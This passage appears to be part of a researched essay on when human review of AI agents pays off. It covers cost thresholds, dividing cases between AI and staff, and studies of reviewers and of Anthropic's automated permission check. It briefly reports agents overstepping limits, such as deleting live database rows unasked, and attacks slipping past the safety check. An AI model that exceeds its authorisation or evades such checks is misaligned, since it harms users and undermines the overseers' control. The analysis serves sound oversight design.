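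Expert checks are still needed when an AI judge scores the answers. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) had one model answer questions about financial reports and a stronger one score the answers. They wanted at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. When they released answers that scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 several times in a row, 5.7% to 8.2% were wrong. Requiring repeated perfect scores met the limit but released at most 1.3% of the answers. Using expert checks to choose the release rule worked better. With 1,000 checks, the method usually could not prove that any rule was safe, and it released 2.5% of the answers on average. With 5,000 checks, it released 24%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong.

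Proving that an AI meets a required error rate takes many more checks when it is only slightly better than required. In Cho and Sun's simulations, the number of checks rose from 600 to 16,300 as the margin below the permitted error rate shrank from five percentage points to one. This matters more when a contract or regulator sets a firm limit than when the threshold is a break-even rate, because a wrong decision about whether to review costs little near the break-even point. For example, reviewing flights booked by an agent with an error rate of 0.3% wastes 10 cents per booking.

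The evidence also goes out of date, because a software update may leave the operator with a record for an agent it no longer runs. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) shows that calibration becomes harder to verify as errors become rarer, and argues that operators must repeat their audits as systems change.

### Rare disasters and shared faults

Rare disasters that an operator has not yet seen can make up almost all of its average loss. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 prescription errors cost $100 each, for a call to the pharmacy and a new box of tablets, and the remaining one kills a patient, a loss the operator values at $4.9 million. The average is $5,000, as in the table. If the agent gets 0.1% of renewals wrong, an operator with 100,000 renewals has probably seen about 100 errors and no deaths. It may then set L at $100 and calculate a break-even rate of 6.25%, which is 50 times too high.

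An operator can estimate the worst outcomes separately, using medical evidence as well as its own records. It can also set a limit on dangerous errors, such as the wrong drug, that applies however good the other results are. Lonkar recommends such limits for critical errors in financial documents. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a cap on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

Errors can also happen all at once. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 bookings a day with an average error rate of 0.1%. That could mean ten mistakes every day, or 999 days without a mistake and one on which a faulty update makes every date wrong. The average loss is the same, but the faulty update costs $6 million in one day and leaves thousands of customers competing for the same replacement seats. Human mistakes rarely cluster this way. When many people rely on one AI's answer, they all receive the same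 error, as *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) points out about summaries of scientific papers.

Full review is less necessary when mistakes share a cause, because catching one can stop the rest. If staff check one booking in 100 throughout the day and notice half of the wrong ones, they will need two checks on average to catch the fault, which will reach about 200 customers instead of 10,000. Over the 1,000 days, this sampling costs $100,000 and saves almost $5.9 million. It works only if the operator can halt the agent immediately and reviewers can detect the fault, which they can't do if they check the dates against the same corrupted calendar.

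Mistakes can spread within one household as well. An agent that enters the wedding on the wrong day may then book the hotel and hire car for the wrong dates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple theoretical model of this. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action or none, depending on whether the expected harm exceeds the cost of review. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In the model's example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. For the wedding, the date is the obvious thing to check because the other bookings depend on it.

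### Who pays for the mistake

The operator and the customer can reach different answers from the same calculation because L and r fall on different people. Suppose the operator refunds one wrong booking in ten, so a $600 mistake costs it $60 on average. If its own staff do the reviewing, its break-even error rate is 3.3%, ten times the rate when everyone's losses are counted. At an error rate of 1%, a $1 review prevents $3 of losses overall but saves the operator only 30 cents. The operator will drop the review, and customers will bear most of the losses. Liability rules partly determine this split, but customers who don't notice a mistake or don't complain bear the loss whatever the rules are.

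If the customer does the reviewing, the operator has the opposite incentive. It doesn't pay for the mother's time, and her confirmation helps it refuse a refund, so it may ask her to approve even a purchase of milk. Many confirmation screens may exist for this reason, although an operator that asks too often will eventually lose customers.

If the operator promised to refund every booking that fell outside the customer's instructions, it would bear the $600 itself, and its calculation would match the customer's. Money is a poorer remedy in the prescription case because a refund cannot restore the father's health, so whoever sets the threshold has to count the harm to him directly.

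### Insisting on review anyway

People may reasonably want a review even when it prevents too few losses to cover its cost. If the mother would pay $2 to make the final decision on the wedding flight, a $1 review is worth having even if the agent never makes a mistake. The same applies to a borrower who wants somebody to explain a refusal. These benefits should be added to p × d × L, but customers value them differently, so an operator should usually make such a review optional.

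Caution is also reasonable while p is unknown, or when a mistake could be irreversible and harm someone who never agreed to the risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot cover every failure of a flexible agent, so people need to supervise it while it works. This is a good argument for watching a new prescription agent closely, but a weaker one for watching a grocery agent with a spending cap, because its unforeseen failures can't cost much.

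A review is worth little if the reviewer can't catch the errors that cause harm, however severe that harm could be. A doctor who signs each prescription renewal in a second adds little protection, and the patient may wrongly believe that somebody has checked the dose. With groceries, a review that catches fewer than one error in 60 is not worth 25 cents, even if every order is wrong.

Review can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If doctors wrongly delay 2% of correct renewals and each delay causes $200 of harm through missed tablets, the break-even error rate for prescriptions rises from 0.125% to 0.225%. If the agent errs in 0.05% of renewals and doctors catch 80% of its mistakes, the average review would prevent $2 of harm and cause $4.

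## Dividing cases between the AI and people

Selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people, can be better than reviewing every case or reviewing none. Suppose an online shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month. In 8,000 of them the facts are clear, for example because the courier's records show that the parcel was lost. The AI gets 1% of these wrong, and the shop's staff get 3% wrong, mostly by misreading dates. The other 2,000 are hard. For example, a customer says the shoes arrived already worn, and the photographs could support either side. The AI gets 15% of the hard requests wrong, and staff get 8% wrong.

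| Who decides | Requests staff see | Errors | Errors if the AI improves to 9% on hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 10,000 | 400 | 400 |
| The AI decides everything | 0 | 380 | 260 |
| The AI decides easy requests, staff decide hard ones | 2,000 | 240 | 240 |

At first, the hybrid avoids 140 of the AI's 380 errors, although staff see only a fifth of the requests. After the AI improves, the hybrid avoids only 20. If each human decision costs $3, the shop pays about $43 per avoided error at first and $300 afterward, which is more than most refunds are worth. The shop could easily overlook this change because the AI's overall error rate has only fallen from 3.8% to 2.6%.

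The hybrid also depends on the shop identifying the hard requests. If it sent staff 2,000 randomly chosen requests, there would be 384 errors in total, slightly more than with no staff.

### Finding the dividing line

Requests don't arrive labelled easy or hard, so an operator needs a rule for dividing them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) derived one in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and tested it on fact-checking. They recruited American adults online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and had a chance of a further $20. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, gave a calibrated probability, x, that each statement was true.

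In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw x. The economists used their answers to estimate V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. An AI acting alone would call a statement true if x is above 50% and false if it is below, so its probability of being right would be the larger of x and 1 − x. The most accurate policy is to automate whenever that probability exceeds V(x) and to ask a person otherwise.

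| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of a person who sees x |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when x was between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. Unlike Chow's rule, the economists' rule uses people's measured accuracy and leaves out the cost of their time. An operator that also counted wages would automate more cases.

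A perfectly rational participant would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing better. Real participants overruled it too often, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1 points. Telling staff that the AI is accurate may therefore help less than showing them how often they are wrong.

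### Five policies compared

In the second stage, a new group of participants judged statements under five policies, each applied to eight statements per person.

| Policy | When the AI decides alone | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Never | The share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |
| People with AI advice | Never | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People with simplified advice | Never | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
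| Hybrid without advice | x up to 39% or from 68% | The share of the remaining statements that are true | 74.7% |
| Hybrid with advice | x below 33% or above 69% | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, slightly better than people deciding every statement with its advice but worse than both hybrids. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with the participants' own estimates in the best possible way reached 75.3%, so the hybrids had gained most of the available benefit.

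Showing people the AI's prediction in the hybrid added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. This is because the AI had already decided the statements on which its prediction was informative. For the rest, a prediction of 55% rather than 45% "true" gives a person little information, and people's accuracy hardly changed with x in that range. A shop could therefore hide the AI's prediction when the AI passes a hard refund to an employee, and probably lose almost no accuracy.

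When people decided every statement, advice cut the time they spent from about 48 seconds per statement to 45. Both hybrids saved far more time. Averaged over all statements, including automated ones, participants spent about 20 seconds per statement in the hybrid with advice and 16 in the hybrid without advice, which left them fewer statements to decide.

The first stage predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within about 1.6 points. This suggests that an operator can compare many possible dividing lines without trying each one, using one set of records that shows what people decided after seeing the AI's confidence and whether they were right. The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which was not quite true. People without advice did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier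 for people.

### A newer model and a smaller gain

GPT-4o dates from 2024. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with AI advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
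| Hybrid with advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide in the hybrid | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The hybrid's advantage over full automation, calculated from unrounded figures, falls from 2.3 points with GPT-4o to 0.4 with Sol. With Sol, people still decide about one statement in seven, but most of those statements lie near the edge of the range where people do better than the AI, so each human decision adds little accuracy. The hybrid needs about 20 human decisions to avoid one error with GPT-4o and about 35 with Sol.

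The second row matters more for companies that involve a person in every decision. With the older model, having a person make every decision with the AI's advice made little difference. The predicted gain over the AI alone is almost a point, but participants in the second stage scored a point below the AI alone. With the newer model, the predicted loss is more than three points, because people would overrule more correct answers than wrong ones.

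The economists did not run a new experiment with Sol. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024, but people who had used better models for two years might defer to them more. The statements that are still difficult for Sol may also be unusually hard for people, in which case even the estimated gain of 0.4 points is too high. When the economists examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so Sol's accuracy is higher than the measured 86.4%. The participants were also amateurs checking trivia, and they lacked the kind of information an employee can get by telephoning the courier.

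### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

The fact-checking result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) below whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 above people alone. A company that gives its staff an AI tool will therefore often see an improvement and may never check whether the tool would do better without them.

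The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made it worse (g = −0.54). One research team had used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
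| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. For example, someone who can tell two species apart will notice when the AI has mixed them up, but people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

In more than 95% of the systems the meta-analysis covered, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against having a person who is less accurate than the AI decide every case, but it provides very little evidence about selective automation. It also covers only research published before mid-2023. AI has since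 overtaken people at many more tasks, so there are probably now more cases in which people lower accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that the participants never had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. Results were somewhat better with this feedback. The difference was largest when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback (g = −0.31), but tended to do better when there was (g = 0.30, although the true figure could be zero). People may find an explanation convincing whether or not the AI is right, and feedback lets them learn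 which explanations to believe.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those tasks may explain the difference. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and still did worse than the AI when it was confident. Employees in a refund department get even less feedback. One who wrongly refuses a refund may never hear about it, and one who wrongly grants it almost certainly won't. An operator that wants its staff to learn would have to investigate some closed cases properly and tell them what it found.

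### Professional radiologists

One might expect professionals to combine their knowledge with an AI's better than amateurs do. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists who diagnosed chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

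The AI had only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments towards it by about 18% but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI. Having the clinical history, which the AI lacked, made them more accurate.

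According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion and wrongly treated its prediction as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks it might be fluid. The AI then reports a 45% chance of fluid, based on the same shadow. The radiologist becomes more confident, as if a second test had confirmed the first. The same could happen with refunds if an employee and the AI both rely on the same photograph of a dented box.

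*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), models the effects of this double-counting mathematically. AI advice adds information the person lacks, but the person also makes errors in using it. If the AI and the person know mostly different things, even a mediocre AI helps. If their knowledge overlaps somewhat, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. If it overlaps heavily, advice is never the best arrangement, and the operator should switch directly from human decisions to automated ones once the AI is good enough. In all three cases, automation eventually becomes the best arrangement if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The model assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, so its results may not hold for people trained to do so.

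The radiology researchers also calculated how best to divide their cases. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division that minimised diagnostic losses was more accurate than radiologists alone and saved about $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading cost. This matches the fact-checking result, but the researchers only calculated the division's effect and did not test it on new patients, and their AI dates from 2019.

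### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that dividing work between AI and people can succeed in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its full results. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. About 90% of the scans went to a single radiologist (*Over-detection and over-surveillance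 in breast screening*).

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first two rows come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and the third from HealthDay (2026). The third row shows that screening with AI was no worse at avoiding missed cancers, but not that it was better. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

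Two features of the Swedish software may explain why radiologists benefited in MASAI, when AI advice gave those reading chest X-rays no benefit on average. The software changed how many people read each scan by directing the second radiologist to the tenth of scans most likely to show cancer. It also marked scans, and marks show radiologists where to look, which a bare probability doesn't. The trial can't separate the effects of these two features. MASAI also compared the hybrid only with people, whereas the chest X-ray study could measure the AI alone.

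At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial is not evidence for unreviewed decisions. The same review of ten years of research describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. A health service might still keep one radiologist, since a missed cancer can be fatal and the women screened haven't agreed to rely on software alone.

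The score could also fail to flag cancers that people miss. When Norwegian researchers compared two versions of the software on past scans, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that surfaced between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. An upgrade can make the AI better at flagging the cases people already catch without improving it on the ones they overlook. An operator that tests its dividing line only on errors its staff have found would overestimate how well the line catches the errors they missed.

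### Quiz teams that beat their AIs

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), people were much weaker than the AI but still improved on its performance, contrary to the usual pattern. The study teamed 23 experienced quiz players with AI agents. For one type of question, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs before choosing a final answer.

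| Who answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AIs | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two AIs is right on each question | 77.6% |
| Players after seeing the AIs | 81.7% |

The third row is a very demanding benchmark because no real team could always know which AI to believe. The players beat it partly because they knew some answers that both AIs missed. In 5.5% of cases, they also reached a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first.

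Several features of the quiz helped. The question writers had exploited known weaknesses of AI, such as wordplay and cultural references, so people and AIs tended to fail on different questions. It is also easier to recognise a right answer than to recall it. A player who can't name a composer may know at once that the AI's suggestion fits every clue, whereas being told that a hotel review is fake doesn't help anyone verify it. Teams also improved as they practised. On the hardest questions, when the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the later rounds. They could not simply have followed the confidence scores, which were little better than chance at identifying the right answer when people and AIs disagreed.

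These advantages would be weaker in most consumer services. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were old by 2026, and customers don't write their requests to exploit a model's weaknesses. Using two AIs and a team of experts would also be expensive for a decision as small as a $40 refund.

On another type of question in the quiz, an AI could answer by itself unless its team had muted it. This resembles having a human on the loop who can switch the AI off. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and together the teams captured 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have gained. But 73% of the mutings came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost points. People could judge whether an AI was worth keeping, but they needed to see it fail first. Waiting for a failure is tolerable in a quiz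 and perhaps when an AI buys groceries, but less so when it books flights.

### When dividing the work succeeds

Across these studies, a hybrid helped when people knew something relevant that the AI didn't and received the cases where that knowledge mattered. The radiologists had the clinical history, the bird-spotters knew birds well, and the quiz players understood the wordplay. Where people had only the same evidence as the AI and were less skilled at reading it, as with the fake hotel reviews, involving them lowered accuracy, and this was true even for professional radiologists.

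An operator can often create the first condition. A refund employee who sees only the form and photographs that the AI saw is in the same position as the hotel-review judges. If the employee can call the customer, ask the warehouse or look at the returned shoes, the 8% error rate may fall and the hybrid may stay worthwhile even after the AI improves. But if the operator can also give the AI the warehouse's records, the advantage disappears.

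The shop can test whether staff still decide hard requests better than the AI by having the AI also decide them in the background, without acting on its decisions. An expert then thoroughly investigates a sample of the requests and checks both sets of decisions against the findings. By a standard statistical calculation, about 320 decisions each from staff and the AI would usually be enough to detect a difference between error rates of 15% and 8%. Detecting a difference between 9% and 8% would take about 12,000 each, but with so small a gap the shop has little to gain from knowing which is better.

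Dividing the work also saves people's time. In the first version of the refund example, the hybrid needs 8,000 fewer human decisions than a fully staffed department. Even a hybrid that was only as accurate as the staff would give them more time for each hard request and reduce approval fatigue. In MASAI, the saving in radiologists' time would have been valuable on its own.

### Automating approvals but not refusals

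A wrong refusal often does more harm than a wrong approval, but dividing cases by confidence treats both errors alike. The AI can instead approve requests by itself and send every refusal to a person. California's rule on health insurance denials works this way.

Suppose the shop's AI would refuse 1,500 of the 10,000 requests, and its 380 errors are 200 wrong approvals and 180 wrong refusals. Staff review all the refusals, correct 120 of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturn 30 that were right.

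| Arrangement | Requests staff see | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 0 | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Staff decide the hard requests | 2,000 | 126 | 114 | 240 |
| Staff decide the refusals | 1,500 | 230 | 60 | 290 |

The middle row is based on the assumption that the confidence-based hybrid leaves the same mix of errors as the AI alone. Reviewing refusals leaves 50 more errors than that hybrid, but about half as many wrong refusals. If a wrong approval costs the shop $40 and a wrong refusal costs $200, including the customer's loss and the shop's lost future business, the errors cost about $21,000 when staff review refusals and $28,000 under the confidence-based hybrid. The shop also pays for 500 fewer reviews when staff review refusals. Dividing cases by confidence is better if the two mistakes cost the same.

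Ideally, the employee should decide the request without knowing that the AI would have refused it. That is difficult if staff know that only refusals reach them. The shop could mix in some requests that the AI would have approved, which would also show how often the AI wrongly approves requests.

Which answer is safe to automate depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily it can be reversed. Banks can decline card payments automatically because customers can quickly reverse the decision. When an AI renews prescriptions, the dangerous mistake is a wrong approval, so it is reasonable to let the AI refer any request to a doctor but limit what it can approve. In the radiology study, the AI was most accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent. Automating those all-clears would be the obvious way to save time, but a wrong one could do great harm by leaving a patient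 untreated.

Researchers have tested automating only one kind of answer in content moderation. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people recruited online to write keyword rules for where an AI could be trusted to identify toxic comments. The AI could take down a comment only if the comment contained one of the keywords and the AI predicted that it was toxic. Other comments stayed up. People set the rules in advance and did not review individual comments.

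This made the AI's removals more precise, meaning that a larger share of the comments it flagged were toxic. With an AI trained on comments from the same community, the combination beat both the AI alone and the keyword rules alone. The rules also improved an AI trained on different data, but that combination did worse than the keyword rules alone. Limiting an AI to one kind of answer therefore can't make up for using it on cases unlike its training data. The design also does nothing about toxic comments that the rules don't cover, though a community might accept that gap if its volunteers could never read everything anyway.

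Customers can also learn to exploit a shop's automated approvals. Once people discover that the AI pays every claim for a parcel "left in the rain", more of them will make that claim dishonestly, and the 200 wrong approvals could become 2,000 without any complaints. The shop can limit the damage by capping how much the AI may refund each customer per year and by investigating a random sample of approvals, including the smallest ones.

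## Testing whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 0.4% of flight bookings wrong, or about one in 250, and an employee approves each booking before payment. If he approves them all without looking, he will be right 99.6% of the time and finish sooner. An approval looks the same in the records whether or not anyone read the booking. Neither he nor his manager will easily notice that he has stopped checking, so the operator has to test its reviewers.

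### How Claude Code users answer permission requests

Some of the best data come from the programming agent Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, for example to run a command. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were harmful. But by June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had also written rules that let some commands through without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

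Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught a mistake, but people who reject that many must be reading at least some of them. A plan covers the whole task at once, whereas permission requests can interrupt a programmer dozens or hundreds of times a day. Similarly, the mother is more likely to read one summary with the date, airline and price than a request for each web page the agent opens. She would still be relying on the agent to book what the summary describes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites interviews in which experienced developers assumed their agents would do what their plans described.

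Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests for permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about it and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

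These people volunteered for the survey and described their own habits, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Salerno and colleagues also warn that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline. Software that learns from past clicks could therefore wrongly treat those approvals as preferences.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the request had changed. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, its automated, AI-based permission check.

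The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command the other missed, so readers can calculate how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

| | The check blocked it | The check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both a human reviewer and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Suppose the same proportions held for flight bookings, where each review cost $1 and each mistake cost $600. Adding the reviewer would then save money only if the agent got more than a fifth of its bookings wrong.

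The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's performance did not change. The testers may have been tired, or they may have reasonably expected the next request to be harmless after seeing 50 harmless ones.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that it can safely run with fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of their own work. On the other hand, people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if real users caught the commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch 54% of them, still far fewer than the check.

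It is less clear how far the result applies outside coding. A price and a date are easier to judge than a technical command, and the mother, who books four flights a year, won't tire of confirming them. An employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day is much more like the testers.

### What the automated check misses

The check's 89% comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach, in which actions went beyond what the user asked for. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026)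 tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. They attribute this result to the different kind of work and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure.

Ji and colleagues did not report how well people would have done on the same tasks. People may do better, because users know what they meant and the check has to infer it. If the mother asks an agent to "sort out the hotel", only she knows whether that includes cancelling the old reservation. Human review is therefore more likely to help with unclear instructions than with obvious dangers, if the user reads the request.

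Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, acknowledged on his weblog that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, has tried to get synthetic attacks past the check, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%.

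Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a company's live database without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

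Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic had already said that the check did not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work with manual approval, which could produce a gap even if both methods caught mistakes equally well. How Anthropic selected the sessions could also matter. If a block by the check makes a session more likely to be flagged, the automated group would contain more sessions in which the danger had already passed. Because all the sessions were flagged, the figures don't show how common serious harm is in ordinary use.

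### Extending the check beyond programmers

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. By 12 November, it was also the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions such as a configuration for health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's August figures concern only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check would judge an email to a landlord or a form on a hotel's website.

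Anthropic does not rely on the check for some consumer actions. According to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the browser version of Claude may not make purchases in any mode, and it always needs the user's explicit permission to delete something permanently or enter sensitive information into a website. For work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic recommends that users supervise Claude closely and review what it does, or return to manual approval. It also advises Claude Code users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the check for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

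Although Anthropic's own testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, switching to manual approval before a risky task makes sense if high-stakes requests are rare and the user reads each one. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the check is arguably a step back for people who already review every action carefully. But a user who approves requests without reading them gains nothing from the switch.

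### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Rest and fewer requests might solve inattention, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August 2026, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It applies Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents, and adds that people can't follow everything an agent does, so they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. If developers train the AI on users' approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval, which would weaken review further.

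The argument covers loss of both attention and skill, but the evidence for the two differs. Anthropic's experiment supports a loss of attention, because the testers' detection rate fell within a single session. They are very unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a dangerous command in that time.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Salerno and colleagues report no new experiment, but they cite initial findings that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. Those findings don't show whether these people would be worse at catching an agent's mistakes months later. A more relevant study they mention, by Balepur and colleagues, found that students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. This suggests that people may never learn a skill if an agent does the work for them, but it doesn't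 show that experienced reviewers lose the skills they have.

One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions while it is working, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. This argument makes slow adaptation plausible, but it doesn't establish that skills decline.

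A better test would measure how well reviewers do the task without AI, then measure it again after they have spent several months overseeing an agent. It would compare them with similar colleagues who kept doing the work by hand, because the cases might have become harder in the meantime. A large refund department could run this test.

Losing a skill matters more for some tasks than others. The mother is unlikely to forget how to read a date, however many flights the agent books. A doctor who only approves renewals might get worse at recognising when a patient needs a different drug. For work that needs such expertise, the paper recommends regular practice without AI. A refund department could have each employee decide 20 requests a week before seeing the AI's proposal. This would keep employees in practice and prevent the AI's answer from influencing those decisions. The shop could also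 compare their decisions with the AI's.

### How to audit reviewers

An audit can start with the records the operator already has. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks and other financial companies, proposes judging an agent's autonomy by how people actually review its work. If the approval log shows that reviewers consistently accept whatever the agent proposes, the agent is rated as more autonomous than it was configured to be. The draft suggests looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of reviews.

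Each pattern in the log can have an innocent explanation. For a shop whose staff review refund decisions proposed by an AI, the main ones are:

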